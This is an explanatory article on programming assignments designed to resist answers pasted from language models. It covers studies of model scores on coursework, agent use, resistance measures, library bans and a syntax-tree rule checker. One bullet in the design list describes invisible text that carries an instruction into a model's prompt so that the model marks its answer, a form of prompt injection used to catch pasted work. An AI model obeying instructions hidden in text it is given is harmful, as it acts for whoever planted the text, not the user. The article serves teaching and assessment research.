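# Programming assignments designed to resist pasted answers from language models, and the limits of the approach

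## What would it mean for a programming assignment to resist a pasted answer?

In a take-home programming assignment, a student writes a working program outside class, usually over several days and without supervision. Since 2022, students have been able to paste such an assignment into a large language model (LLM, or simply model), a program trained on large amounts of text and code to write answers to text requests. The answer is often a program good enough to submit. Some teachers responded by moving the marks to supervised exams, and others openly allowed models. Still others kept the take-home format and tried to design tasks on which a pasted answer fails. They forbid certain library functions, choose unusual programming languages, join several problems into one, give each student different data or alter the wording. Whether these designs work depends a good deal on which model the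 student has and how the student uses it.

### What an assignment contains

Most assignments start from a specification, a written description of what the program must do. Many add starter code, a partly finished program with gaps for the student to fill. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, a number-guessing game from an introductory Python course at Purdue University. The starter code supplied the function headers, placeholder comments and the order of the steps, but left out the key details of the logic.

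The teacher usually also writes tests, each of which pairs an input with the output that a correct program gives. An autograder runs the submitted code on these tests and computes a mark from the results. *Autograder+* (2025) describes two platforms, Gradescope and Autolab, that do this for whole classes at once. Automatic marking can be rigid. Two exercises in *Explain Your Code* (2026) gave points only when the output matched exactly, so a student with correct logic but the wrong print format could score zero. A model's code can fail for the same reason, so a failed submission does not always mean that the problem was unsolved.

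Much of the research concerns CS1 and CS2, the first two university programming courses. CS1 introduces programming, and CS2 covers basic data structures, the standard ways of organising data in a program. *What do "CS1" and "CS2" mean?* traces the names to a curriculum from the ACM, the main professional society for computing. It also reports a survey in which instructors agreed on what the names generally mean but disagreed about how much each topic mattered, so a result from one university's CS1 may not apply to another's.

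### How a model turns a specification into code

A language model writes its answer one small fragment at a time. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how this produces working programs. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, the first line of a Python function and a short description of its purpose. Codex continued the text with the body of the function, which they then tested for correctness. Because the picks are partly random, the same request produces different programs on different occasions, and some may pass the tests while others fail.

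Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories, including a great many answers to exercises. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A standard CS1 exercise is likely to have many published solutions too, in slightly different versions, so a model can reach a correct answer either by reproducing a solution from its training data or by putting one together from more general patterns.

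A model can reproduce code from its training data without copying it word for word. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave an open model the start of a function from its training data that calculated sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities. The model supplied the correct rates for all three, but structured the code quite differently. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that function, made up rates for cities in the United States. Such cases were rare, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions in their samples, which they had filtered for distinctive logic. Python functions whose behaviour the largest model reproduced in new code had on average about 83 close variants in the training data, against about 14 for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experience that much-repeated exercises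 are easy for models.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model is recalling an answer or applying a general skill. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) define the "memorization advantage" as the gap between a model's performance on an input it has seen and on a similar one it has not. To estimate it, they changed prompts in small ways that a human reader would ignore and measured how sharply the answers got worse. An abrupt drop suggests recall, and a gradual one suggests that the model has learned the underlying method. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt drop can also mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Models also don't necessarily recall published material. On Defects4J, a public collection of software bugs that many researchers suspected models had memorised, the eight older open models in the study were less sensitive to changes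 than on other bug-repair collections.

A teacher might conclude that a new problem is a safe one. The Codex experiment is evidence against this, since Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 of their test problems by hand to keep published solutions out. Three of their examples:

| Task | Chance that one answer from Codex passed |
|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 |
| Sum the odd numbers that stand in even positions | 0.17 |
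| Decode a string in which each group of three characters has been rotated | 0.005 |

Chen and colleagues could not rule out that similar problems existed somewhere, but the three tasks were about equally new, and their difficulty for Codex differed by a factor of 180. Current models are far stronger than Codex, so the figures are out of date. Still, putting a new story around a familiar calculation removes the published answer without making the calculation any harder.

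### Three ways of using a model

In the simplest case, a student copies the assignment into a chat window and submits whatever comes back. Shao and colleagues collected 146 usable submissions, with their chat transcripts, from a 50-minute class activity at Purdue in which the instructor allowed language models. Fifty-two students asked once for a complete solution and submitted it unchanged. Another 37 kept asking for the whole solution, either changing their instructions or just telling the model to fix it.

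A student can also run the program and paste back the error message. In the Purdue class, 35 students went through similar cycles, alternating between requests for code and requests for repairs. Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026), in *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, describe such a user most exactly and use the term "minimally engaged student". This student gives the model every file the teacher provided, asks for a finished submission, runs it, pastes back the exact error if it stops, and submits the result. None of these steps requires the student to understand the program. The term "copy-and-paste use" covers both a single paste and this exchange of errors.

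The third option is to hand the whole folder to a coding agent, a model with tools to edit files, run programs, read the errors and try again without a person in between. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) defines an agent as a model that runs in a loop towards a goal with access to tools. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small agent for teaching whose main loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the software around the model sends it the task and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with the name of a tool to list the files, read one, search for a phrase, run the tests or finish. The software carries out the request, adds the output to the record and repeats the loop, up to a fixed limit. Engineers call this software, with its tools, instructions and time limit, the harness.

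Students have less to do when they use an agent than when they use a chat window. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), an agent told to implement a specification "in a single python file" produced a working program that needed no manual edits. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a Brazilian course that required students to use agents, and found that half of the students' recorded prompts had 15 words or fewer and some were just the word "continue".

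An invented exercise shows how much the choice of use can matter. The task is to write a function that returns the number of words in a text file. The instructions add that the program should count words as the sample tests do, and the folder contains a starter file, a test script and this sample text:

```
The well-
known dog's bone
```

The test expects four words, because it treats the word broken across two lines as one. A student who pastes only the instructions will probably receive something like this:

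```
def count_words(path):
    return len(open(path).read().split())
```

The function splits the text at every space and line break, returns five, and fails the test. If the student pastes back the message "expected 4, got 5", the model has evidence of a mistake but not the text that caused it. It may guess that a broken word is the cause, or it may change how the function handles the apostrophe and fail again. An agent can open the test script and the sample, join the two halves of the word, run the tests and stop once they pass.

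Nothing in this exercise is hard to compute. The single paste fails because it lacks one fact, which is in a file the student didn't paste. A student who pasted every file might well pass on the first attempt. Teachers can't count on students leaving files out, since at Purdue 123 of the 146 students gave the model the code skeleton and 92 gave it the full instructions.

### Measuring resistance

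Kaltchenko and Tiwana, who were testing homework in quantum programming, put a number on all this:

R = 1 − C/N

N is the number of separate attempts with a model, and C is the number that end in a submission that runs and passes the grader. If 2 of 20 single pastes pass the word-counting exercise but all 20 attempts with an agent do, the exercise's resistance is 0.9 to single pastes and 0 to the agent. R therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, the manner of use and the grader. The date matters too. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where one computing teacher held that resistant programming assignments are no longer possible, and the facilitator replied that they are possible but might last a semester.

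Research on code generation uses a related pair of measures. The chance that one attempt passes all the tests is pass@1, which equals 1 − R when both count the same kind of attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is pass@k. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem by generating n answers, of which c turn out to be correct, and then calculating

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

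The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one correct answer, and averaging this over all problems gives the final score. Codex passed 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure applies only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the hundred. A student can do this when the autograder accepts repeated submissions and shows the mark each time, so a high R on a single attempt then offers less protection than it seems to.

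Other writers use the word more loosely. *Designing Programming Courses in the AI Era*, a guide hosted by MIT, rates the "AI-resistance" of forms of assessment as low, medium or high, with written homework lowest and oral exams highest. These ratings are judgements about whether a student could pass without understanding. They do not require running a model and are not comparable with R.

### Completion, authorship and learning

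Discussions of resistant assignments often conflate three claims: that a model cannot do the task, that the student did the work, and that the student learned from it. R bears only on the first, which is why Kaltchenko and Tiwana restrict their measure to completion. A student can still submit a friend's solution to a task that no model can complete. Nor does a model's success on a task show that any particular student relied on it. Ten of the Purdue students consulted a model but submitted code entirely different from what it had written.

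Authorship becomes hard to determine when agents write the code. Pinto and colleagues studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build a web application, and 17 pairs listed a public address for theirs. In a survey that 33 of the students answered, the typical respondent claimed half of the ideas and a fifth of the code. Among the 15 whose records allowed a comparison, the share of the code that students claimed was unrelated to what they had declared when saving their work. More than half of the survey respondents said that they could not modify the program without the agent, and 58% denied that they could explain any part of it to a colleague. The students broke no rule by using agents, finished the task and had some claim to have designed the result, but often did not understand it.

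The evidence on learning is thinner. An instructor at the workshop had set an open-ended project in a systems programming course of 700 students. About half the class met or exceeded expectations, but failure rates on the in-person tests rose. The instructor thought that the students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", and did not blame cheating. This is one teacher's interpretation, and there was no comparison group. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), an experiment with Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct, likewise concludes that good scores with a model need not reflect deeper understanding. It offers only slight evidence that students become dependent on models. Of the five students who did best on a problem without a model, four said that they used models only sometimes or rarely outside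 the study.

### The designs and the reasons behind them

Each of the common designs rests on an assumption about where models are weak.

- Forbidding library functions rules out the short solution that most published code uses, so the model has to build the operation from simpler parts and keep to the ban throughout.
- A less common language offers a model fewer examples to draw on; *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) puts the number of public repositories for five deliberately strange languages at between 340 and more than 60,000 times below that for Python.
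- Joining several problems into one program multiplies the chances of a mistake, because every part has to be right and the parts must not disturb each other.
- Multi-part assignments on the course's own starter code require an answer that fits an existing structure, which is why the Purdue instructor combined a skeleton with details that are easy to get wrong, such as keeping count of attempts over several rounds.
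- Personalised data give each student different values, so that a shared answer fails and each student has to run a program to get the right output.
- Altered wording, such as the swapped words and missing characters in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), should lead a model to a wrong program while the student notices nothing odd.
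- Pictures and references to course material keep part of the task out of the pasted text, and McDanel and Novak (2025), in *Designing LLM-Resistant Programming Assignments*, identified both as weak points of the models of that time.
- Hidden text, invisible on the page but copied along with the rest, can carry an instruction that makes the model leave a telltale mark in its answer.
- Open-ended tasks name something that the student must demonstrate and leave the choice of program to the student, so there is no complete problem statement to paste.

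Several of these designs withhold information from the model, so they become much less effective once an agent can open every file in the folder. Banned functions, rare languages and joined problems are instead supposed to make the programming itself harder for a model. If that reasoning is correct, they should resist an agent as well as a single paste.

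## How well do language models solve ordinary course assignments?

To judge whether a redesigned assignment resists language models, teachers need to compare it with the ordinary assignment it replaces. If a model fails both versions half the time, the redesign is no more resistant than the original. Models' failure rate on ordinary coursework has dropped quickly since 2021, and studies from the same year often disagree about how low it is.

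### From Codex to GPT-4

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues ran the first such test in computing education in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They gave Codex 23 questions from real CS1 exams and compared its results with those of students who had taken the same exams (*The Robots Are Coming*, 2022). Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues report Codex's success rate as 78.3% in *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023). Lepp and Kaimre list the experiment among those in which an AI tool reached the top quarter of the class, in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026). Exam questions are short, however, so a good result on them doesn't show how well a model would do on a project that takes a student several days.

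Savelka and colleagues therefore tested whole courses. They used 599 exercises from three Python courses then running. Of these, 530 were multiple-choice questions and 69 were coding activities that made up eight larger projects. They compared the models with the courses' pass marks, not with students. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, had found in March 2023 that GPT-3.5 failed all three courses. By June the group had results for GPT-4 that made most of that conclusion out of date. Two of the courses use only multiple-choice tests, with five tests per course and a pass mark of 70% on each, and GPT-4 passed all ten.

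The third course depends mainly on the projects. For these, a script imitated a student who pastes error messages back to the model. It sent the model's code to the course autograder, returned the feedback to the model and submitted the revised code. It stopped when the code earned full marks or the model returned the same code twice in a row.

| Model | Project marks, first submission | After feedback |
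|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4 | 71.7% | 83.4% |

GPT-4 ended with full marks on four of the eight projects. Its worst result was on the project about debugging, restructuring, testing and packaging code, where it earned 14 of 95 points at first and 42 after 34 resubmissions. Savelka and colleagues attribute most of the lost points to actions the model could not take and information it did not have. Some activities required moving files or typing commands, and the researchers did not attempt them. For the testing task, students could see which lines their tests had missed, while the model received only a percentage. One data file was too long to fit in the request, and GPT-4 wrote the correct program once the researchers gave it a few sample records and the expected output. It also had trouble with exact formatting and could not split a piece of text that made one line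 81 characters long when the limit was 79.

A coding agent faces few of these obstacles, so most of the failures are weak evidence of what a student can get today. Savelka and colleagues expected questions written to exploit a model's weak points to stop working soon because models had improved so fast. They were more hopeful about coding tasks that depend on outside files and tools, but agents later learned to handle such tasks.

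### Sorting exercises by what ChatGPT got wrong

Other teachers used the failures to guide how they designed exercises. *Recommendations to Create Programming Exercises to Overcome ChatGPT* (Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche, 2023) reports a test on 22 homework exercises from a first-semester course at the Technical University of Munich, which 65 students took in the winter of 2022–23. The instructor pasted each exercise into ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and submitted the unedited code to the course's autograder. ChatGPT's answers averaged 55%, and the students averaged 86.4%. The pass mark was 50%, so a student who only pasted answers would have passed.

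ChatGPT beat the student average on four exercises: printing text, using Java's standard collections, writing general-purpose data structures, and solving recursion problems stated as formulas. It scored no more than 30% on three others. One required an unfamiliar library, one used pictures to specify a calculator's window, and one used an animated image to show what the program should do. Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche judged two more exercises impossible for ChatGPT. Both required students to extend a game from an earlier week. ChatGPT had not seen the existing code and generated its own classes and methods, which did not fit that code.

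Diagrams were a barrier only in some file formats. Two of the exercises that ChatGPT solved came with a diagram of the program's structure saved in a text-based format, so a student could copy it into the chat with the rest of the exercise. An ordinary image file would have kept the diagram's information out of the chat.

The study ends with eleven recommendations, several of which depend on the limits of chat interfaces at the time. These call for a shorter problem statement, instructions scattered as comments over several files, a partly written program, and an image of the desired result. ChatGPT could not interpret the images, and the student had to collect everything else by hand. Two other recommendations depend on how a model tends to answer. Requiring a particular algorithm relies on the model using the usual one instead, and checking for plagiarism relies on its answers to different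 students starting to look alike.

The remaining five depend less on the model. Hiding the test cases until the deadline deprives all students of feedback, whether they or a model wrote the code. Changing the test inputs on every run catches programs that only print stored answers. The other three are measuring speed and memory use, marking code quality, and asking for documentation. These raise the standard of the submission, but a student can also ask a model for fast, tidy and documented code.

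Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche then applied the recommendations to three programming exercises in the final exam. They call these exercises "unsolvable with ChatGPT alone" because adapting its code took about 30% longer than solving them without it was expected to take. Their claim is about whether cheating is worth the effort, not how well the exercises resist ChatGPT. It also applies only to these three exercises; on the 22 homework exercises, repairing ChatGPT's code until it earned full marks still took 74% less time than the average student spent.

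The students' exam results are weaker evidence. Students averaged between 52.8% and 64.9% on the three exercises, and the pass rate was 54.4%, compared with 73.8% for the homework. Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche read the gap as a sign that students had used ChatGPT at home, though they admit this is hard to prove. A supervised exam in which students are told only whether their code compiles would be harder than homework even if nobody had used ChatGPT. Because supervisors kept ChatGPT out of the room, the exam also could not show whether the new designs would deter students from using it at home.

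Popescu made a similar attempt in an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, *Developing AI-Resistant Assessments in an Introductory Computer Science Class*. The course also runs as an open online course, so any remedy had to work for very large numbers of students. Popescu tested the free version of ChatGPT and then the paid one, looking for categories of problem that other instructors could use. The candidates included interpreting pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), questions with more than one correct answer, and long, complex problem statements. A category found this way is known to resist only the version tested, which is presumably why the thesis needed a second stage.

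### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later models have removed some of these categories. Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026), in *WIP: Low Effort, High Grades?*, a study for the American Society for Engineering Education, imitated a student who wants a good grade for little work. They gave 24 assignments from three engineering courses, as screenshots or plain text, to six models popular with students in 2025 and submitted the answers with minimal intervention. GPT-5-Thinking had the highest overall score, 98.5%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 93.1%.

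All six models scored 100% on the four code-writing tasks from an introductory Python course. Four tasks are too few to rule out that these models would fail one ordinary assignment in ten. The rest of the study suggests that harder material would not have lowered the scores much. On long algorithm-design questions, which required pseudocode and an argument that the method was correct, every model averaged above 96%. The lowest scores were on short questions about numerical concepts, where Claude Sonnet 4 got 86.9%. Teaching assistants marked those answers mixed in with real students' work, without knowing which were which.

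Lepp and Kaimre provide the best comparison over time, because they gave chatbots the same assessments in 2025 and 2026. Their course at the University of Tartu in Estonia teaches Java to 270 to 330 students a year. Each of its two tests asks for a complete program with several interacting classes, and the final exam consists mostly of short questions about concepts. These assessments are timed, but the programs are similar to those in take-home assignments. Lepp and Kaimre pasted in the Estonian text with no further instructions and marked only the first answer, using the same rules as for students. They used three versions of each test.

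| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16 | 29.49 |
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.9 |
| Student median | 15.7 | 14.75 | 27.33 |

The two low scores in the table have trivial causes. In one of its three answers to the first test, Copilot wrote three single quotation marks in a row, so the program did not compile and scored zero under the course's rules. Claude lost all 16 points on one version of the second test because it left out an import statement, the line that makes a library available. With these errors fixed, Copilot's answer would have earned 15 points and Claude's 16. A student who pasted the compiler's error message into the chat would very likely have received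 a corrected program.

Between the 2025 and 2026 evaluations, ChatGPT's exam average rose from 23.82 to 31.01, which moved it from the bottom quarter of the class to the top quarter. In 2025 it got every question about stacks, a basic data structure, wrong, but in 2026 it handled the topic well. The comparison with students is less striking on the first test, where the median student's score of 15.7 was already close to the maximum.

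The remaining errors were mostly in the exam. All five chatbots wrongly stated that a Java interface, a list of methods that a class must provide, cannot contain constants. When a question asked for every valid answer, they often gave only one, so Popescu's category of questions with several correct answers still caused them some difficulty. They also did badly at matching code to pictures of the graphics it would draw. On the programming tests, the lost marks came from details such as an unspecified file encoding, or methods left accessible to the whole program when the task implied that they should be private. The chatbots did better at writing whole programs than at answering short questions about the concepts behind them, so longer assignments may not be safer.

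Both studies tested single answers from chatbots. Reports on agents come mainly from teachers who tried them on their own courses, and they give few numbers. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments*, writes that agents could complete every assignment in an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon University on building software around machine-learning models. The course has 100 to 170 students and focuses more on engineering trade-offs, risks and teamwork than on writing code, so its assignments were far from standard exercises. In response, Kästner redesigned most of the course's assessments.

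Another instructor, who teaches a course called Tools in Data Science, had set a remote exam so hard that students complained in 2023 about an "impossible" test. *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?* describes how the instructor gave one question from the September 2025 exam to OpenAI's Codex, by then the name of a coding agent. The agent opened the exam page in a browser, worked on the question and checked its answer with the page's "Check" button. This took about six minutes and cost about 50 cents. *Let AI Take Your Exams* (2026) reports that by June 2026 two people had set the same agent, now running GPT-5.5, to work through a complete exam. One gave it little more than the web address, while the other told it to keep trying each question until the answer was correct, which it could do because the exam checked answers on request.

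In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI can complete "almost" all written assignments set for the university's undergraduates, as Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. This is a judgement across all subjects and does not include a score for programming. The Tartu scores come from chatbots that stronger models have since overtaken, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what a student can get from a chatbot at the end of 2026.

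### Why studies of the same period disagree

Studies disagree partly because of the age of the models they tested. *Large Language Models in Computer Science Education* (Raihan, Siddiq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 125 studies written up to June 2024 and found mixed results on whether models could complete programming tasks. Most of the studies had used GPT-3.5, some because GPT-4 did not exist yet and others because it cost money. A paper published in 2024 may therefore describe a model from 2022.

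But even results for the same model can differ widely. Tang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Programming Solutions*, gave GPT-3.5 fifty textbook exercises, some of them in several languages, and judged 83 of the 90 resulting programs correct. Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche found an average of 55%, but they cite a report by Lau and Guo of another introductory course in which ChatGPT averaged 96%.

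The choice of problems explains much of this. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, all 70 programs for short exercises were correct, but only 6 of 10 were correct for long exercises and 7 of 10 for exercises that modified existing code. The incorrect programs usually missed a detail in a long description or lacked something taught in an earlier exercise. A study's average therefore depends heavily on how many long exercises it includes. Tang and colleagues also made the text self-contained by pasting in the program wherever a textbook said "modify the program in Figure X". ChatGPT failed the two exercises in Munich that depended on earlier code because it was not given that code.

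Results also depend on how the programs are graded. Two teachers marked the textbook programs, mostly by reading them, and could accept any reasonable choice of names. An autograder can reject a program for using the wrong class or method names, just as it can for printing in the wrong format. The Munich exercises supplied a template with class and method names, but ChatGPT repeatedly made up its own.

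Models' results on pictures depended on what the pictures contained. Most of the models that Chen, Eggl and colleagues tested did about as well with screenshots of written questions as with typed text, and the exceptions came from misread equations and numbers. On the Tartu exam, which included pictures of red circles and black squares, all five chatbots scored poorly at identifying the code that had drawn them.

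Researchers also differ in how much help they give the model after its first answer. Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche reported the 55% for unedited code and separately recorded the time needed to repair it. Piccolo and colleagues, whose study Savelka and colleagues cite, tested ChatGPT on 184 exercises from a beginners' bioinformatics course. It solved 75.5% of them on the first attempt and 97.3% with feedback. A paper that reports only the first-attempt figure makes about a quarter of the exercises look resistant, although a student who told the model what went wrong could get nearly all of them solved.

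Giving a model several independent attempts can change the result, even without feedback. Savelka and colleagues set GPT-4 to give its most probable answer each time so that others could repeat the experiment. When they re-examined 67 questions about code that it had answered wrongly, it got 8 of them right once they allowed some randomness. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) instead gave each model every problem five times.

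Finally, most of these studies report average marks, which do not show how many exercises resist a model. An average of 55% could mean that a model passed about half the exercises outright and failed the others, or that it earned partial credit on every one. In the first case, a teacher could pick out the exercises the model failed and keep using them.

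## Does forbidding library functions stop a model?

Forbidding part of a language is one of the easiest changes a teacher can make to an exercise that models already solve. The teacher keeps the problem and adds a rule, such as no built-in sort, no dictionaries, no imports or no recursion (functions that call themselves). Students then have to write by hand what the library would otherwise do. The correct output does not change, so the teacher can reuse the old test cases.

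Forbidding library functions can have three effects. It may make the exercise harder for a model by ruling out the most common solution. It may expose students who paste the problem without the rule, because their answer will contain a forbidden function. And it may teach students how the library function works. A ban can achieve one of these without the others. For example, it might catch careless pasting but not stop a model that is given the rule.

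Models tend to fall back on familiar solutions. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models on 865 programming problems and inspected the 114 that all six failed. One problem, from the set that OpenAI's researchers wrote to test Codex, was to determine whether a string of brackets contains at least one pair nested inside another. Every model instead checked whether the brackets balanced, which is a textbook exercise. Sharifloo and colleagues counted 45 cases of this kind. Knowing the conventions sometimes made stronger models do worse. When a problem called for every address in a network, Claude Sonnet 4 left out the ones that programmers normally skip, while the weaker Llama 3.3 included them all and passed. But a ban on library functions is harder to overlook, because it is an explicit statement of how the exercise differs from the usual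 one.

### Counting words with lists and loops

Suppose an exercise asks for the k most frequent words in a text, with ties going to the word that appears first. The usual Python answer relies on `Counter`, a library tool that counts the items in a list:

```
from collections import Counter

def top_words(text, k):
    return [w for w, n in Counter(text.lower().split()).most_common(k)]
```

The teacher now adds a rule: use only lists, loops and if statements, with no imports, dictionaries or sets, and without `sort`, `sorted`, `max`, `min` or `count`. The autograder can enforce this without running the student's program. Python's `ast` module converts code into a syntax tree, in which every import, name and loop is a separate node. A short checker goes through the nodes and reports the forbidden ones:

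```
import ast

NODES = (ast.Import, ast.ImportFrom, ast.Dict,
         ast.DictComp, ast.Set, ast.SetComp)
NAMES = {"dict", "set", "sort", "sorted", "max", "min", "count"}

def check(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        name = getattr(node, "id", getattr(node, "attr", None))
        if isinstance(node, NODES) or name in NAMES:
            what = name or type(node).__name__
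            print(f"line {node.lineno}: {what} is not allowed")
```

Comments are not in the syntax tree, so the checker ignores a comment such as "sort the words here", which a plain text search for "sort" would flag. But it still rejects a harmless variable named `count`, and it misses `__import__("collections")`, which loads the library through what looks like an ordinary function call. A stricter version would let students call only a short list of functions, such as `len`, `range` and `append`.

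A student who pastes the problem without the rule will probably get the `Counter` answer, and the checker will print "line 1: ImportFrom is not allowed". If the student pastes that message back, the model may well replace `Counter` with a dictionary and sort the result. That breaks the rule again and produces two more messages. But each message tells the model another part of the rule, so a few rounds should be enough. A student who includes the rule from the start skips those rounds, and a coding agent that has the checker can run it without the student's help. The final answer should look something like this:

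```
def top_words(text, k):
    words, counts = [], []
    for w in text.lower().split():
        for i in range(len(words)):
            if words[i] == w:
                counts[i] += 1
                break
        else:
            words.append(w)
            counts.append(1)
    result = []
    while words and len(result) < k:
        best = 0
        for i in range(len(counts)):
            if counts[i] > counts[best]:
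                best = i
        result.append(words.pop(best))
        counts.pop(best)
    return result
```

The first half of the program keeps two parallel lists, one of the words and one of their counts. The second half finds the largest count, moves its word to the result and repeats this up to k times. The program is longer than the `Counter` version but contains nothing obscure.

### When the prompt leaves the rule out

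Cipriano and Alves (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Avoid Instanceof*, used six assignments from a second-year Java course at Lusófona University in Lisbon to test models on one of the course's rules. The rule discourages `instanceof`, a keyword that tests which class an object belongs to, because programs that rely on it are harder to modify. In one assignment, students must find the employee with the highest hourly rate at a company where only the consultants have one. Checking whether each employee is a consultant would work, but students lose marks for it. The course expects them to design the classes so that the program doesn't need the check.

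The extract of the instructions printed in the paper does not mention `instanceof`. The models were therefore in much the same position as if a student had pasted the assignment and forgotten to include what the teacher said in class. GPT-4 met the course's rules on code quality in four of the six assignments, and GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in three each. Bard's score may be one too high, since the paper prints Bard code that uses `instanceof` for an assignment that the results table marks as compliant.

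All three models used `instanceof` in the company assignment, so the ban on it exposed their unedited answers. But even in 2023, the best of them, GPT-4, gave an acceptable design as soon as Cipriano and Alves typed "Change the code to not use instanceof". GPT-3.5 needed three prompts and Bard four.

Some of the repaired programs had flaws that a keyword check cannot detect. The programs from GPT-3.5 and Bard assigned a rate of 0 to employees without an hourly rate. This works for finding the highest rate, but it would give the wrong answer if the company later wanted the lowest. Bard's program also returned the salary instead of the hourly rate.

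Teachers sometimes treat any feature they have not taught as a sign of pasted code, even without an explicit ban. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, a 2024 study, gives reason to doubt this sign. Some students in the study had trouble with generated code because it used Python features they did not know. But when shown a one-line function built on a list comprehension, a compact way of making a list, 20 of 33 students at Wellesley College and 9 of 24 at Oberlin College said it was similar to code they would write themselves. With an explicit ban, the teacher at least does not have to guess who wrote the code, because the student loses marks for breaking the rule either way.

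### Forbidding one technique after another

If a model can get around one ban, a teacher might try several. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, tested this with a method they call "denial prompting". They took 199 problems of the easiest grade from the contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 solved a problem, and a second request to GPT-4 listed the techniques in the solution, such as for loops or if statements. The researchers forbade one of these at random and had GPT-4 solve the problem again, for up to five rounds. The resulting collection of problems and bans, NeoCoder, can then serve to test any model. These are GPT-4's own results:

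| Techniques forbidden | Problems | Correct | Followed every ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 16.1% | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 199 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 198 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 194 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 176 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 97 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0% |

Resistance to a single attempt is above 0.98 with three bans, but it was already 0.84 with none, so the bans account for only a small part of it. The bans are also far harsher than anything a course would impose. They came from GPT-4's own solutions, so they targeted the techniques it tended to use, and they could rule out loops and if statements. The method adds each ban without first checking that the problem can still be solved. GPT-4 also judged whether the answers followed the bans, although in a pilot it had found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found. The results are for a 2023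 model, so they are weak evidence about the models students can use now.

In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed one of these weaknesses. They built 551 Python problems by adding successive bans in a similar way, but kept each new ban only if a model could still find a working solution within a few attempts. The strongest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% of the problems on the first attempt. This score does not show how many of the failures were due to the bans, because Wang and colleagues started from a difficult set of problems and discarded those that GPT-4 solved five times out of five. Some problems were also faulty, since expert reviewers judged only 89.1% of a sample from the whole benchmark valid.

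They also found that, among models of the same family, larger ones wrote more correct programs but strayed less from the standard solution. This suggests that size alone does not stop models from relying on standard solutions, the habit that bans exploit. Letting a model reason at length before answering clearly improved its results under bans, but made almost no difference on problems that only combined material from different fields. Models that reason in this way are now common, so the older results probably overstate how well a ban works.

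### How well models follow several rules at once

Other benchmarks test rules that programmers might set at work. Few of these rules are library bans, but the results show what happens to compliance as rules accumulate. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, wrote 30 rules that a program can check automatically, often with the same kind of syntax-tree analysis as in the word-counting exercise. They added up to five rules to each of more than 2,000 problems and tested 31 models. On everyday programming tasks, these percentages of answers followed every rule:

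| | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules | 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, all rules in one prompt | 88.8% | 76.3% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5, all rules in one prompt | 82.9% | 67.6% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5, rules added one at a time | 84.9% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 55.3% | 48.5% |

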